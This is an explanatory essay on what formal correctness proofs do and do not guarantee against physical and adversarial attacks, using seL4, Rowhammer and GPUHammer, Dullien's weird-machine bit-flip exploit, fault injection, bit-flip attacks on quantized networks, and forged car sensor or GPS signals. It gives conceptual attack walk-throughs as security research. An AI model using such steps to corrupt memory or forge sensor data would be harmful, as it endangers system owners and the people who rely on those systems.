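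Assembly code gives instructions directly to the processor. seL4 has about 340 lines of it on Arm, which run mainly when the processor enters or leaves the kernel. Among other things, they save the interrupted program's registers and restore them afterwards. A mistake there could put the saved values in the wrong place or give one program's values to another, even if all the C code were correct.

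About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into its first state. The step-by-step proof requires R to hold in that state. If the boot code placed two kernel objects so they overlapped, the verified code could later damage one while legitimately changing the other. The proof also assumes that the machine has loaded the right kernel, so it does not cover an attacker who replaces the kernel's file on disk before the machine starts.

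Hardware management concerns the processor's caches, including the translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using tables that the kernel maintains. The TLB keeps copies of recent translations. If the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program and updates the table, but an old translation stays in the TLB, the program can still write to the page and overwrite any data the kernel has stored there. In *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation*, Syeda (2019) calls the consistency of the TLB with memory security critical even for verified kernels such as seL4. The 2009 proof left the relevant operations to ordinary testing.

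A related weakness concerns the kernel's own use of virtual memory. The developers proved the conditions that they believe keep the kernel's view of memory consistent, but the proof checker did not check that they had found every condition. They ask readers to trust that they did.

The hardware assumption is that the machine works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it and that it stays within its operating conditions. This assumption is false if a memory chip changes a bit without an instruction from the processor.

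Direct memory access, or DMA, lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. The memory management unit, the hardware that keeps programs out of each other's memory, checks the processor's accesses but not the device's. An attacker who controls the card's driver can program the card to write the next incoming packet to an address inside the kernel. The card then overwrites the kernel's data with the attacker's, even though all the kernel's code ran correctly.

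DMA gives an attacker by far the most control of any item on the list, since the attacker can choose both the address and the new contents. That is almost certainly enough to cause a violation. DMA also weakens what seemed to be the proof's most generous feature, which is that ordinary programs, including drivers, can behave in any way. The exception is a driver that can direct a device to write to memory, which engineers have to verify or otherwise make sure behaves correctly. Some processors have a further unit that restricts devices, and seL4 can use it, but the seL4 project describes those configurations as unverified.

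### Bugs that the proofs did not cover

The seL4 developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of code or assumption that the proofs leave out, including the boot code, the compiler and the hardware.

These figures come from the project itself, but its release notes show the same pattern. Interpreting them depends on what "verified" means. The proofs cover only the C code produced by particular combinations of the many options in seL4's source code. A kernel built with a different combination is still called seL4 but contains code without a proof.

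The notes on seL4 version 13.0.0 describe a flaw that let a program crash the kernel by making it follow a null pointer, an address that points to nothing (seL4, 2024). The proof rules out this kind of error, but it did not cover the faulty code, which was used only in unverified configurations that combine several processor cores with support for virtual machines on Arm. Version 14.0.0 fixed another crash, caused by incorrect records of virtual processors. That flaw affected every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, again only in unverified configurations, this time on Intel-type processors (seL4, 2025).

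Two other bugs are closer to what the proofs cover. The first affected 64-bit Arm. According to the notes on version 13.0.0, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Potential vulnerabilities*, a program could ask the kernel to discard the cached contents of a page that the program was not allowed to write, and the processor then raised a fault inside the kernel. The second affected 32-bit Arm, the architecture with the most extensive proofs. According to seL4 (2026), a program could use an out-of-date capability to request a cache operation on a page that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this, and the operation could crash it.

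Both crashes involve cache operations, which the proofs assume have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. That assumption is true only if the kernel uses the operations correctly. The developers probably did prove that the surrounding code followed its specification, but the model of the processor did not include the fault. An attacker could therefore break the assumption with an ordinary request to the kernel, which shows that breaking an assumption does not always require special equipment. Version 16.0.0, which contains the 32-bit fix, concentrates on validating assumptions and adding checks to unverified code. Some of its other fixes came from proofs about configurations that the developers had not verified before.

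### Rowhammer

A Rowhammer attack breaks the hardware assumption from within an ordinary program. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip regularly refreshes every row. Reading one row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. The attack exploits this as follows:

1. The attacker's program finds memory that it may read and that lies in a row next to the victim's data.
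2. It reads that memory over and over, while making sure that each read reaches the chip and does not stop at a cache.
3. The disturbance drains charge from a cell in the neighbouring row faster than the refresh can restore it, and the bit in that cell flips.
4. The victim's program reads the altered value and carries on.

Every instruction the attacker runs is a permitted read. seL4's model includes these reads, since it allows ordinary programs to do anything within their own memory, but it omits their effect on neighbouring rows. The victim's program has no bug either, so a correctness proof has no flaw to rule out.

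Until 2025, researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer only on memory attached to ordinary processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) extended it to the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which run most machine-learning models. On an Nvidia A6000, they flipped up to eight bits across four banks of memory, despite defences built into the memory chips. Their attack code ran on the GPU without special privileges and could alter the data of another user who took turns on the same GPU. SecurityWeek reports that a single flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and that Nvidia confirmed the findings.

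One bit can matter this much because of the way computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number. For 0.5 these bits are 01110. Flipping the first of them gives 11110, which changes the number to 32,768. Flipping the last of the 16 bits would change 0.5 to only about 0.5005. A model that multiplies its inputs by thousands of stored numbers can easily tolerate the small change, but the large one can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

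The attack may not violate a specification. If engineers had proved only that the GPU program multiplies correctly by whatever numbers are in memory when it reads them, the program could meet that specification with an accuracy of 0.1%. Similarly, the attacker did not violate the specification by replacing 7 with 8 in the sorted list.

For seL4, a flipped bit always breaks the hardware assumption, but the damage depends on where the bit is and which guarantee is at stake:

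| Location of the flipped bit | The kernel follows its specification | Programs change only what they may write |
|---|---|---|
| Spare memory that nobody reads | holds | holds |
| The attacker's own data | holds | holds |
| Another program's data | holds | fails |
| The access rights in the attacker's capability | fails | fails |

In the third row, the flip is in the memory of ordinary programs. The functional specification allows it, because that memory may change in any way while those programs run. The integrity theorem does not, because the attacker had no right to cause that write. In the last row, the flip turns a read-only capability into one that permits writing. When the attacker uses it, the kernel grants a request that its specification requires it to refuse.

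A Rowhammer attacker has much less choice over which bits to change than one who controls a DMA device. Only some cells flip, and the attack works only if one of them can hold a bit that matters. But the attacker may be able to influence which data those cells hold, and flipping one bit did enough damage in the GPU attack.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it detect changes and often undo them. Nvidia pointed its customers to this feature, and AMD's security notice *GPUHammer* describes how the memory on AMD's own graphics products either fixes a flip or reports it. If the memory fixes the flip before the program reads the data, the program gets the value that the proof assumes. If it can only report an error, the machine can stop before using the bad value, which protects its results but interrupts its work. Such codes can handle only a limited number of flips in each block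 of data, so the proof then depends on an assumption about how many bits an attacker can flip at once.

### The dispute about proving hardware assumptions

Some critics conclude from attacks like these that formal proofs cannot offer strong guarantees about machines in the physical world. They argue that a proof is about symbols, and that physics provides no complete set of symbolic rules for a real machine. In their view, engineers can only estimate how likely a bridge or a drone is to fail.

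Steve Omohundro, who advocates building AI and its infrastructure to be provably safe, draws the opposite conclusion. He replies that engineers already work with layers of models and justify each layer by the one below. In a chip, a digital model of ones and zeros rests on a physical layout, which rests on the behaviour of electric fields and materials. Rowhammer succeeds because an attacker can reach below the digital layer. His ideal remedy is chips that provably implement the digital model, so that no sequence of reads can flip a bit.

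In terms of A → [P]G, Omohundro wants to take the statement "memory changes only when something writes to it" out of A and prove it from a more detailed model of the chip. This would be an improvement, because the new assumptions might be much harder for a program to break. But the proof would still depend on assumptions about things like how quickly charge leaks from a cell and whether the factory built the chip as designed. People have to measure these things, which can vary from one chip to the next. Omohundro partly accepts this. He warns that an attacker could invalidate an engineer's model of a component by interfering with its manufacture, and says that models should cover such weaknesses too.

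The seL4 developers take a position between the two. They think engineers could in theory eliminate every specific assumption on their list, and point out that other research groups have already verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. But they also say that some bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people must check it by means other than proof.

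The most defensible view seems to be that a proof with physical assumptions is still valuable, although critics are right that no theorem guarantees what a physical chip will do. Klein and colleagues say that their proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", so attackers have to look for flaws in the specification or the assumptions, and defenders can concentrate there too. That benefit is smaller against an attacker who can easily break an assumption, which is why Rowhammer deserves more attention than cosmic rays. A Rowhammer attacker can keep trying until a useful bit flips, whereas a cosmic ray flips one at random.

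Omohundro also proposes a way to protect the many vulnerable chips already in use. Researchers would build a formal model of the electrical disturbance and identify every pattern of reads that can flip a bit. AI systems would then rewrite programs, with proofs that the new versions never produce those patterns. He doubts that any other technique could solve the problem.

But the dangerous reads come from the attacker's program, and the attacker has no reason to let anyone rewrite it. The plan protects a shared machine only if every program it runs has such a proof, or if some other mechanism limits the reads of programs that don't. It also requires a model that covers every dangerous pattern on every chip in use. Omohundro describes past defences as a cat-and-mouse game that the attackers are winning, and the GPU attack got past defences inside the memory. Where engineers cannot rule out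 flips, they can add them to P as steps that the attacker may take, and prove what remains true.

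## Proofs that allow the attacker to corrupt memory

Adding bit flips to P makes A → [P]G harder to prove, because G must also hold after every run in which the attacker has flipped something. An exact specification will usually fail, since the program cannot detect that a stored 2 used to be a 3. Engineers can still hope to prove a weaker specification, perhaps one that limits what the attacker can gain. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* compares two versions of a small program for keeping secrets. An attacker who can flip one bit of the program's data gains almost nothing against one version but can completely defeat the other.

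### The machine the programmer wanted

Dullien begins with the intended finite-state machine, which is the machine the programmer would like to have. It has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. By definition it has no bugs. Since nobody can buy this machine, the programmer writes a program that makes an ordinary computer imitate it, so Dullien describes the program as an emulator.

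The machine in his example takes two 32-bit numbers at a time, a password p and a secret s, and follows these rules:

- If p or s is zero, it outputs 0.
- If it already holds a secret under p, it outputs that secret and deletes the pair.
- If it holds nothing under p and has fewer than 5,000 pairs, it stores the new pair.
- If it holds nothing under p and is full, it outputs 0.

To withdraw a secret, a user sends the password with any non-zero number in place of the secret.

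A state of the intended machine is the set of pairs it holds. A state of the computer includes the contents of every memory cell and the program's current line, so the computer has far more states. Dullien sorts these into three kinds. A sane state represents some state of the intended machine. Many sane states can represent the same one, because it doesn't matter where in memory a pair is stored. A transitory state occurs partway through a step, for example when the program has written a password but not yet the secret that goes with it. The computer always reaches the intended sane state from a transitory state, whatever input arrives next, and outputs nothing on the way. Dullien calls every other state weird.

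A computer can enter a weird state through a bug, a hardware fault or a damaged copy of the program. The program normally doesn't detect this, so it keeps applying its usual steps to data they weren't designed for. The attacker chooses the inputs and therefore which steps run, so the inputs work like instructions for an unintended computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. He defines exploiting a program as bringing it into a suitable sane state, moving it from there into a weird one, and then sending inputs that make it violate a security property.

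A correctness proof in the sense of the earlier sections shows that software can never reach a weird state on its own. Dullien (2016) calls this property "orthogonal" to being impossible to exploit in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, a talk on the same example. Being impossible to exploit requires that every weird state a given attacker can reach leads back harmlessly to a sane one.

### What counts as a violation

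The secret-keeper should give a secret only to someone who knows the password. But anyone might guess a password, so Dullien states the property as a limit on probability. The attacker first sends the machine any inputs they like. A defender then picks p and s at random and stores them, and the attacker sends more inputs. If the attacker sends n inputs in all, the property is:

probability that the machine outputs s ≤ n / 2³²

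An attack that sends a million inputs may therefore succeed about once in 4,300 attempts. A strategy violates the property only if it does better than guessing, so one run with a lucky guess is not a violation.

Dullien then also allows the attacker to stop the program once, at any moment, flip any single bit in memory, and resume the program. The attacker cannot change the seven cells that serve as the processor's registers. The attacker also cannot change the program's instructions, because the example computer stores them separately from its data.

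This attacker is stronger than a Rowhammer attacker, who is limited to the cells that happen to flip. Dullien chose a strong attacker because a program that resists it also resists weaker ones.

### The linked list fails

One version of the program stores each pair in three neighbouring cells, which hold the password, the secret and a pointer, the address of the next entry. The program links the entries in use into one chain and the free entries into another. To look up a password, it follows the pointers along the first chain.

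In Dullien's attack, the attacker stores three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8, and the defender's pair then goes into cells 9 to 11. The attacker withdraws two of these pairs and stores two others in the same cells, say with passwords 31 and 32 and secrets 301 and 302. The entry in cells 3 to 5 now ends with the pointer 6, which leads to the entry in cells 6 to 8. Everything is still in a sane state.

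The attacker then flips the last bit of the pointer, which changes it from 6 (110 in binary) to 7 (111). An entry that starts at cell 7 instead of cell 6 has all its parts in the wrong places:

| Cell | What it holds | What the program takes it for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | the attacker's secret, 302 | a password |
| 8 | a pointer | a secret |
| 9 | the defender's password | a pointer |

The rest of the attack needs only two inputs:

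1. The attacker sends 302 as a password. The program finds it in cell 7 and outputs the contents of cell 8. It then returns the supposed entry to the chain of free entries. To do this, it writes the address of the first free entry, 12, into the cell it takes for the pointer. That cell is number 9, so 12 replaces the defender's password.
2. The attacker sends 12 as a password, and the program outputs the defender's secret.

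The attacker sends nine inputs in all. Guessing alone would have about a 1 in 477 million chance of succeeding within nine inputs, but with the flip the attack works practically every time, without the attacker ever learning the defender's password.

During this attack, the program runs only its own instructions, in an order the programmer allowed. The attack succeeds because, like a return address, a pointer controls what the program does.

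### The flat array holds

The other version keeps its pairs in 5,000 fixed slots of two cells each. A zero in the password cell marks an empty slot. The program finds a password by checking the slots in order. Memory contains no pointers, so the attacker cannot flip any.

Dullien's proof shows that whatever an attacker gets with a flip, another attacker could get without one by sending some extra inputs. He lists five things a flip can do to the stored pairs:

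| What the flip does | Resulting state | How to get the same output without a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a password | sane | withdraw the pair and store it under the new password |
| Changes a secret | sane | withdraw the pair and store it with the new secret |
| Turns a password into 0, so the pair disappears | sane | withdraw the pair |
| Makes two passwords equal | weird | keep one pair under a password nobody uses, and send that one when needed |
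| Turns a secret into 0 | weird | send a zero, to which the program replies 0 |

An attacker must know a pair's password to withdraw it. If they flip a bit in the defender's password, which they don't know, the result is another number they don't know, so their guesses are no more likely to succeed. If they flip a bit in the defender's secret, they still need the password to get anything out.

The paper leaves readers to check the list against the program, and it omits flips in empty slots, which the 2016 talk covers. If a flip puts a password into an empty slot, sending that password makes the program output 0 and empties the slot again. The published code clears only the password when it frees a slot, so its output could also be an old secret, but only one that the program has already given out.

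The extra inputs are necessary because the program always uses the first empty slot. To put a pair into a particular slot, the attacker without flips may have to fill up to 4,999 slots with dummy pairs and empty them afterwards, which takes at most 9,998 inputs. Dullien rounds this up to 10,000. So if the original property holds without flips, an attacker with one flip and n inputs succeeds with probability at most:

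(n + 10,000) / 2³²

For nine inputs, the attacker's chance of success is at most about one in 429,000, whereas success is almost certain against the linked list. For a million inputs, the flip raises the limit by only 1%. Dullien states his result as a limit of n/2³¹, twice the original. For n below 10,000, that doesn't quite follow from his argument, but it is probably true because the extra inputs are mostly dummies that don't help the attacker guess.

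### The property, the data structure and the attacker

The array protects the secrecy of stored data but not its accuracy. If the owner stores 500 and the attacker flips the last bit, the owner gets back 501. A flip in the password locks the owner out. The exact specification, which requires the program to return the number it received, is therefore false for both the array and the linked list once the attacker can flip a bit, while the secrecy property is false only for the linked list.

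The array's protection also depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose the attacker could flip a bit in a register. The array starts at cell 6, so the second slot occupies cells 8 and 9 and the third occupies cells 10 and 11. If the attacker's pair is in the second slot and the defender's is in the third, the attacker withdraws their own pair and stops the program just before it reads the secret. A register then holds the address 9 (1001 in binary). Flipping one bit changes the address to 11 (1011), so the program outputs the defender's secret. An attacker who can overwrite a whole memory cell doesn't need good timing. They can replace the defender's password with 12 and then send 12.

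Leaving lucky guesses aside, the results are:

| What the attacker can do once | A stored secret comes back unchanged (either version) | Secrecy in the array | Secrecy in the linked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only send inputs | holds | holds | holds |
| Flip a bit in memory | fails | holds, with a slightly higher limit | fails |
| Flip a bit in memory or a register | fails | fails | fails |
| Overwrite a memory cell | fails | fails | fails |

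Chlipala's claim that corrupted state either was unimportant or gives the attacker a simple means of attack is therefore hard to judge until someone specifies a property and an attacker. The number in the array matters to its owner, but flipping one of its bits doesn't help anyone steal it.

The example is encouraging because the proof covers every way of using the flip, including ways nobody has thought of. But the array program has only 45 lines. Dullien says it is "supremely difficult" to show that a complex system cannot be exploited, and notes that experts have often dismissed memory errors as harmless until somebody exploited them. His talk suggests that an attacker with a flip may need only a single linked list to gain full control, provided they can make the program add and remove entries. A kernel such as seL4 relies on linked lists throughout, so a similar proof for it would be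 far harder and might well be impossible without changing the data structures. Avoiding pointers can also make a program slower, since the array program may have to search all 5,000 slots to find one password.

### Faults at any point of a run

Attackers can also disturb the processor while it runs, with a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a brief change in its voltage or clock signal. These attacks mainly threaten small devices that an attacker can hold. To analyse them, researchers let P include a fault at any step, up to a fixed number of faults per run.

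One common fault makes the processor skip a jump, the instruction that sends a program to a different place in its code. Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks*, give an example with two branches, only one of which should run. In the branch for x ≠ 0, the variable m is 3 and n is 1. The other branch adds 2 to n. The variables m and n must differ at the end, and without faults they always do. A jump at the end of the x ≠ 0 branch takes the program past the other branch. If the processor skips that jump, both branches run and n becomes 3, the same as m, which violates the requirement.

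An older fault model assumes that the attacker can reverse the test that chooses a branch. The program still runs exactly one branch under that model, so the analysis finds nothing wrong. The older model can also produce false alarms, because it includes some faults that a skipped jump could never cause. Zhou and Wang found violations in 90 of 112 test programs with their model and in 76 with the older one. A proof that a program tolerates faults therefore applies only to the faults included in its model.

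To find the violations, their tool gives every jump an unknown yes-or-no value that decides whether the processor skips the jump. A jump inside a loop gets a separate value on each pass. The tool then looks for a combination of inputs and skipped jumps that makes the program break its requirement without exceeding the permitted number of faults. One of the test suites contains eight versions of a program that checks a PIN, and the tool found violations in five of them with one fault and in all eight with two.

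The tool searches for violations but doesn't prove that there are none. Its model also leaves out corrupted data, although Zhou and Wang expect that flipped memory bits would be straightforward to add.

Other researchers have proved that particular defences work. The simplest defence is repetition. If a program copies a value from one place to another twice, skipping either copy does no harm. Adding 1 twice would give the wrong answer, so the program has to put the sum in a spare register and then copy it back, doing each step twice. Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014), in *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks*, provide replacement sequences for almost all the instructions of a common Arm instruction set and formally prove that these tolerate a skipped instruction. They also warn that attackers can inject two faults in practice, which defeats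 some countermeasures. *A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections* (2023) therefore gives each protected program a protection level, the number of faults beyond which it may behave in uncontrolled ways.

A program can also check itself and stop when it detects a fault. Pesin, Boulmé and colleagues (2025), in *Formally verified hardening of C programs against hardware fault injection*, added two such defences to CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. They proved that the defences don't change what a program does when there are no faults. They then extended the definition of the compiler's internal language to include faults, and proved that the program either catches each attack or shows no observable effect from it. The program may still stop early under this guarantee, so an attacker can prevent it from finishing. Stopping is much better than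 accepting a wrong PIN, but if the program controls a car's brakes, stopping might be no better than continuing with the fault.

Chamois-CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* lists a further defence that loads data from memory twice to protect it against alteration. This should catch a fault that disturbs one of the loads, but probably not a Rowhammer bit flip that happened before both, since they would return the same wrong value.

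Detection can also come late. In *From low-level fault modeling (of a pipeline attack) to a proven hardening*, Michelland (2024) combines compiler and hardware changes and proves that the system detects faults by the end of every basic block, a stretch of code without jumps into or out of its middle. The program may compute with wrong values until then, so engineers have to consider what it could output before the check.

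### Flipped weights in a neural network

In the earlier example, one flipped bit turned a weight of 0.5, stored as a 16-bit fraction, into 32,768. Many small devices instead use quantized networks, which store each weight as a whole number of 4 or 8 bits and multiply it by a fixed step size. A flip does less damage there because no bits hold an exponent. It changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, where the largest weight or bias in the layer is 127 steps from zero. A change of that size can still change the network's answer.

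Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, describe BFAVerifier, which they present as the first tool that can decide whether a given network tolerates such flips. The property has the same form as A → [P]G, with the flips as part of P:

for every input x and every permitted attack ρ, if φ(x) then ψ(N_ρ(x))

Here φ describes the inputs of interest, N_ρ is the network after the attack, and ψ describes acceptable outputs. For an image of a handwritten 7, φ might cover all images within a small distance of it, and ψ might require the network to output 7. The attacker may change one parameter (a weight or bias) by flipping up to four of its bits.

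Checking every altered network separately would take too long. A network with 129,900 parameters of 8 bits each has more than a million possible single flips, and about 21 million possible attacks with up to four flips in one parameter. BFAVerifier checks many flips together. Suppose a weight is 85, or 01010101 in binary. A single flip can change it to 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117, 21 or −43. The tool treats the weight as an unknown number in a range that contains these values, and calculates limits on the network's output. If the worst case within those limits is acceptable, no permitted flip of that weight can cause a violation. If not, the tool divides the range into smaller ones and tries again. It passes any parameters it still can't prove safe to a slower, exact solver, which either proves them safe or finds a flip that causes a violation.

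Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on 8-bit networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They took 55 pairs of a network and a safety property, each already proved to hold without flips, and tested every pair with limits of one, two and four flips, for a total of 165 cases. The tool proved that the property still held under the flips in 14 cases, found an attack in 133, and ran out of time in 18.

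Yet the fast analysis alone had cleared between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters, depending on the property. One vulnerable parameter among thousands is enough for the attack to succeed. Testing a network with random flips can therefore be misleading, because nearly all of them would have done nothing.

The results for handwritten digits were more mixed. On six small 8-bit networks, with single flips and no other change to the image, the tool proved 51 of 120 cases safe and found attacks in the other 69. Two larger networks, with 300 and 500 hidden neurons, did much better:

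| Hidden neurons | Cases | Proved to tolerate the flips | Attack found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| 500 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

These cases included 4-bit and 8-bit weights, up to four flips, and small changes to the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks seem more robust. This may be because each weight contributes less to the answer, but size does not explain everything. Among the small networks, one with 150 hidden neurons tolerated single flips in all 20 cases, while one with 250 failed in all 20.

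They also tried the fast analysis on networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons and about six million parameters, but checked only a random sample of the parameters. A sample is useful for comparing methods, but it cannot show that the whole network is safe. Checking flips in two parameters at once would be much harder, because a network with 129,900 parameters has more than eight billion pairs. The single-parameter limit seems reasonable for an attacker who can barely get one useful flip, but it is less convincing after GPUHammer, which flipped several bits.

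### Recovery from any state

All these proofs assume a limit on how much the attacker can change. In 1974 Edsger Dijkstra described self-stabilizing systems, which need no such limit. A self-stabilizing system reaches a legitimate state from any state within a finite number of steps, and then remains in legitimate states unless something disturbs it again.

One of Dijkstra's examples is a ring of machines that take turns, perhaps to use a shared printer. Take three machines, each storing a number from 0 to 3. The rules are:

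- Machine 0 has a turn if its number equals machine 2's. When it has finished, it adds 1 to its number, going from 3 back to 0.
- Machines 1 and 2 each have a turn if their number differs from that of the machine before them. When they have finished, they copy that machine's number.

A state is legitimate if exactly one machine has a turn. If the state is 0, 0, 0, machine 0 goes first and changes it to 1, 0, 0. Machine 1 then changes it to 1, 1, 0, and machine 2 changes it to 1, 1, 1, after which it is machine 0's turn again.

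Suppose an attacker changes the numbers to 2, 0, 2. All three machines then have a turn and may use the printer at the same time. They return to a single turn without any machine detecting that something was wrong. If machine 1 or 2 finishes first, only one turn remains. If machine 0 finishes first, the numbers become 3, 0, 2, which gives two machines a turn, and the next move leaves one.

The ring recovers from every other state as well. At least one machine always has a turn, so the ring never gets stuck. Only machine 0 creates new numbers, and there are more possible numbers than machines, so machine 0 eventually reaches a number that neither of the others holds. The others can then get this number only by copying it round the ring. When the number reaches machine 2, all three machines hold it and the state is legitimate.

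The proof assumes that the attacker cannot change the rules themselves and stops changing the numbers for long enough for the ring to recover. An attacker who keeps changing them can prevent the ring from ever recovering. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens before the ring recovers. If G requires that two machines never print at once, the attack on the ring violates it, and later recovery doesn't undo the violation. Self-stabilization would be useless for the secrecy of the password program, because a leak can't be reversed.

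The ring can recover because any legitimate state will do, so the machines don't need to return to the numbers they held before the attack. But a stored secret or a trained weight has only one right value, which usually can't be worked out from the rest of the system. Restoring it requires a second copy or an error-correcting code that the attacker hasn't also corrupted.

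## Sensor readings under the attacker's full control

A program can compare a stored number with a second copy, because both are inside the machine. A sensor reading should match something outside the machine, such as a car's speed, which the program can access only through readings. Whether a forged reading violates a specification therefore depends on whether the specification is about the reading or the speed itself.

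Xiang and colleagues give each measured quantity in their braking car two variables, one physical and one sensed. The physical speed v_p and the physical distance to the obstacle d_p change according to the laws of motion and determine whether the car crashes. The controller receives the sensed values v_s and d_s and uses them in its calculations. When the sensors work, every control cycle begins with the steps v_s := v_p and d_s := d_p, which copy the physical values into the sensed ones.

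### A forged speed of 10 metres per second

The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the car could still stop afterwards. If the car accelerates at A metres per second squared for a whole control cycle of ε seconds, its speed rises from v to v + Aε and it covers vε + Aε²/2 metres. The distance left must then be longer than the new stopping distance, (v + Aε)²/(2B). Rearranging this gives the controller's check:

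2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)

If A = 2, B = 5 and ε = 1, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with the obstacle 60 metres away, the left side is 600 and the right side is 400 + 7 × 42 = 694. The controller must therefore brake, and the car stops after 40 metres, 20 metres short of the obstacle.

Suppose an attacker makes the sensor report 10 m/s. The right side falls to 100 + 7 × 22 = 254, so the controller may accelerate. If it does, one second later the car is travelling at 22 m/s and needs 48.4 metres to stop, but has only 39 left. Even if the attack ends at that moment and the car brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at about 9.7 m/s, or 35 km/h. The attacker could also leave the speed reading alone and make the distance sensor report 100 metres. The left side would then be 1,000, which is more than 694, so the controller could again accelerate.

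A forged reading can be absurd, such as a speed of −7 m/s, which would mean that the car was moving away from the obstacle. This reading makes the right side −35, so the controller may accelerate at any distance. The engineers could make the program reject negative speeds, but it would still accept a forged reading of 10 m/s, which is an ordinary speed for a car.

A forged reading of 40 m/s has the opposite effect. The right side becomes 2,174, so the controller brakes and the car stops 20 metres short of the obstacle. If the attacker keeps sending 40, the car never moves again. The guarantee d_p > 0 still holds, because it doesn't require the car to move.

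The engineers could add a requirement that the car eventually reaches some point short of the obstacle. But the model lets the controller brake at any time, so in some runs the car never reaches that point even without an attack. The engineers would first have to specify when the controller must accelerate. A forged high speed would then be a sufficient attack on the new requirement, just as a forged low speed is on the original one.

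### Three specifications for one crash

The engineers might specify only the controller, requiring it to accelerate only if d_s and v_s pass the check. They can prove this for every pair of readings without assuming anything about the sensors. When the attacker forges a speed of 10, the controller accelerates and meets its specification. The attack is tolerated, but the specification does not cover the crash. Xiang and colleagues mention a demonstration in which false GPS signals led a yacht's autopilot off course. If the autopilot's specification was to keep the reported position on the planned line, the autopilot could have met it throughout.

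Engineers usually want a guarantee about the road, such as d_p > 0. They can prove this if the model contains the steps v_s := v_p and d_s := d_p, which assume that the sensors are accurate. These steps belong in P because the assumption must hold in every cycle, and A describes only the start of a run. A forged reading breaks the assumption whether it can cause a crash, like a reading of 10, or cannot, like a reading of 40.

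The engineers could also keep d_p > 0 as the guarantee but allow any sensor reading. As with the swapped list, the attack is then a counterexample, so no proof exists.

| What the specification requires | How the model treats the speed sensor | Is there a proof? | Verdict on the forged 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller accelerates only if the readings pass the check | it may report anything | yes | tolerated, and the specification is silent about the crash |
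| The car never reaches the obstacle | it reports the true speed | yes | broken assumption |
| The car never reaches the obstacle | it may report anything | no | counterexample to the specification |

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* claims that sensors are either unimportant or an easy way to violate the specification. This is true of the braking car with the specification d_p > 0, but it does not protect the car. If the sensor may report anything, the specification cannot be proved, so an attack that violates it contradicts no proof. The engineers can get a proof by adding v_s := v_p to the model, but that proof covers only cars whose speed sensors are accurate. When a guarantee about the world depends on a single sensor, a correctness proof cannot exclude an attacker who controls that sensor's readings.

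Engineers can easily assume that sensor readings are accurate without noticing. Many models use a single variable for both the measured speed and the actual speed. In *Eliminating Inter-Domain Vulnerabilities in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ruchkin, Rao and colleagues describe how the assumption can also slip in between two groups of engineers. Their example is a car that measures the distance to the car in front with a laser sensor and over a radio network on which cars exchange their positions. Fog can disable the laser. Engineers analyzing reliability consider which sensors might fail and assume the others are trustworthy, so they would treat the radio network as a working backup. But outsiders can reach that network, so an attacker could wait for fog and then send the car false positions.

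Ruchkin and colleagues propose writing the assumptions and guarantees of each analysis as a formal contract, so that a program can detect when the result of one analysis breaks an assumption of another. Engineers can use the contracts to see which sensors their safety argument relies on, but the contracts don't make those sensors harder to attack.

### A forged GPS signal and a faulty GPS receiver

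A proof can exclude a flaw in signal-processing software, but not a forged signal. GPS receivers are vulnerable to both.

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a repeating code. The receiver generates its own copy and shifts it in time until the two line up, which shows how long the signal took to arrive. Multiplying this delay by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. With four satellites, the receiver can work out its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A spoofer broadcasts imitation signals with the wrong delays. If the imitation of one satellite's code arrives a millionth of a second late, that satellite seems 300 metres further away. The civilian signal is easy to imitate because its format is public and nothing in it proves where it came from.

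Nighswander, Ledvina and colleagues (2012) write in *GPS Software Attacks* that a receiver under a spoofing attack "operates properly just with bogus input data". They investigated whether an attacker could also exploit flaws in the receiver's software. For about $2,500, they built a device that receives the real signals and broadcasts altered ones, including changes to the messages that give receivers the date and the satellites' positions. With it, they could crash an expensive professional receiver by radio. They estimated that a 45-second broadcast could disable up to 30% of the receivers in a worldwide network of reference stations, which other systems rely on for precise positions.

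Suppose engineers specify that a receiver must keep running whatever signal arrives, and must output the position that fits the delays and messages it received. The crash violates this specification, so a proof that covered all of the receiver's software would rule it out. The engineers would not need to list the malformed messages, just as Chlipala argues. Spoofing is a tolerated attack, because the false position is the correct answer for the false signal. Nighswander and colleagues divide their recommendations in the same way. They suggest stronger verification to prevent software errors, but separate devices to detect forged signals and, in the long term, a way for receivers to authenticate signals.

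Some attacks combine a false input with a software bug. Nighswander and colleagues could set a receiver's date to 2038, when the clocks of many computers overflow. The receiver might report exactly what the signal contained, while a computer that relies on it fails because of its own bug. A proof that the computer handles every possible date would rule out this failure, but the computer would still have the wrong date.

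With authentication, engineers no longer have to assume that only satellites broadcast on the GPS frequency, but they do have to assume that no attacker has the key. Even without the key, an attacker might be able to mislead the receiver by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them slightly later, because the receiver calculates its position from signal delays.

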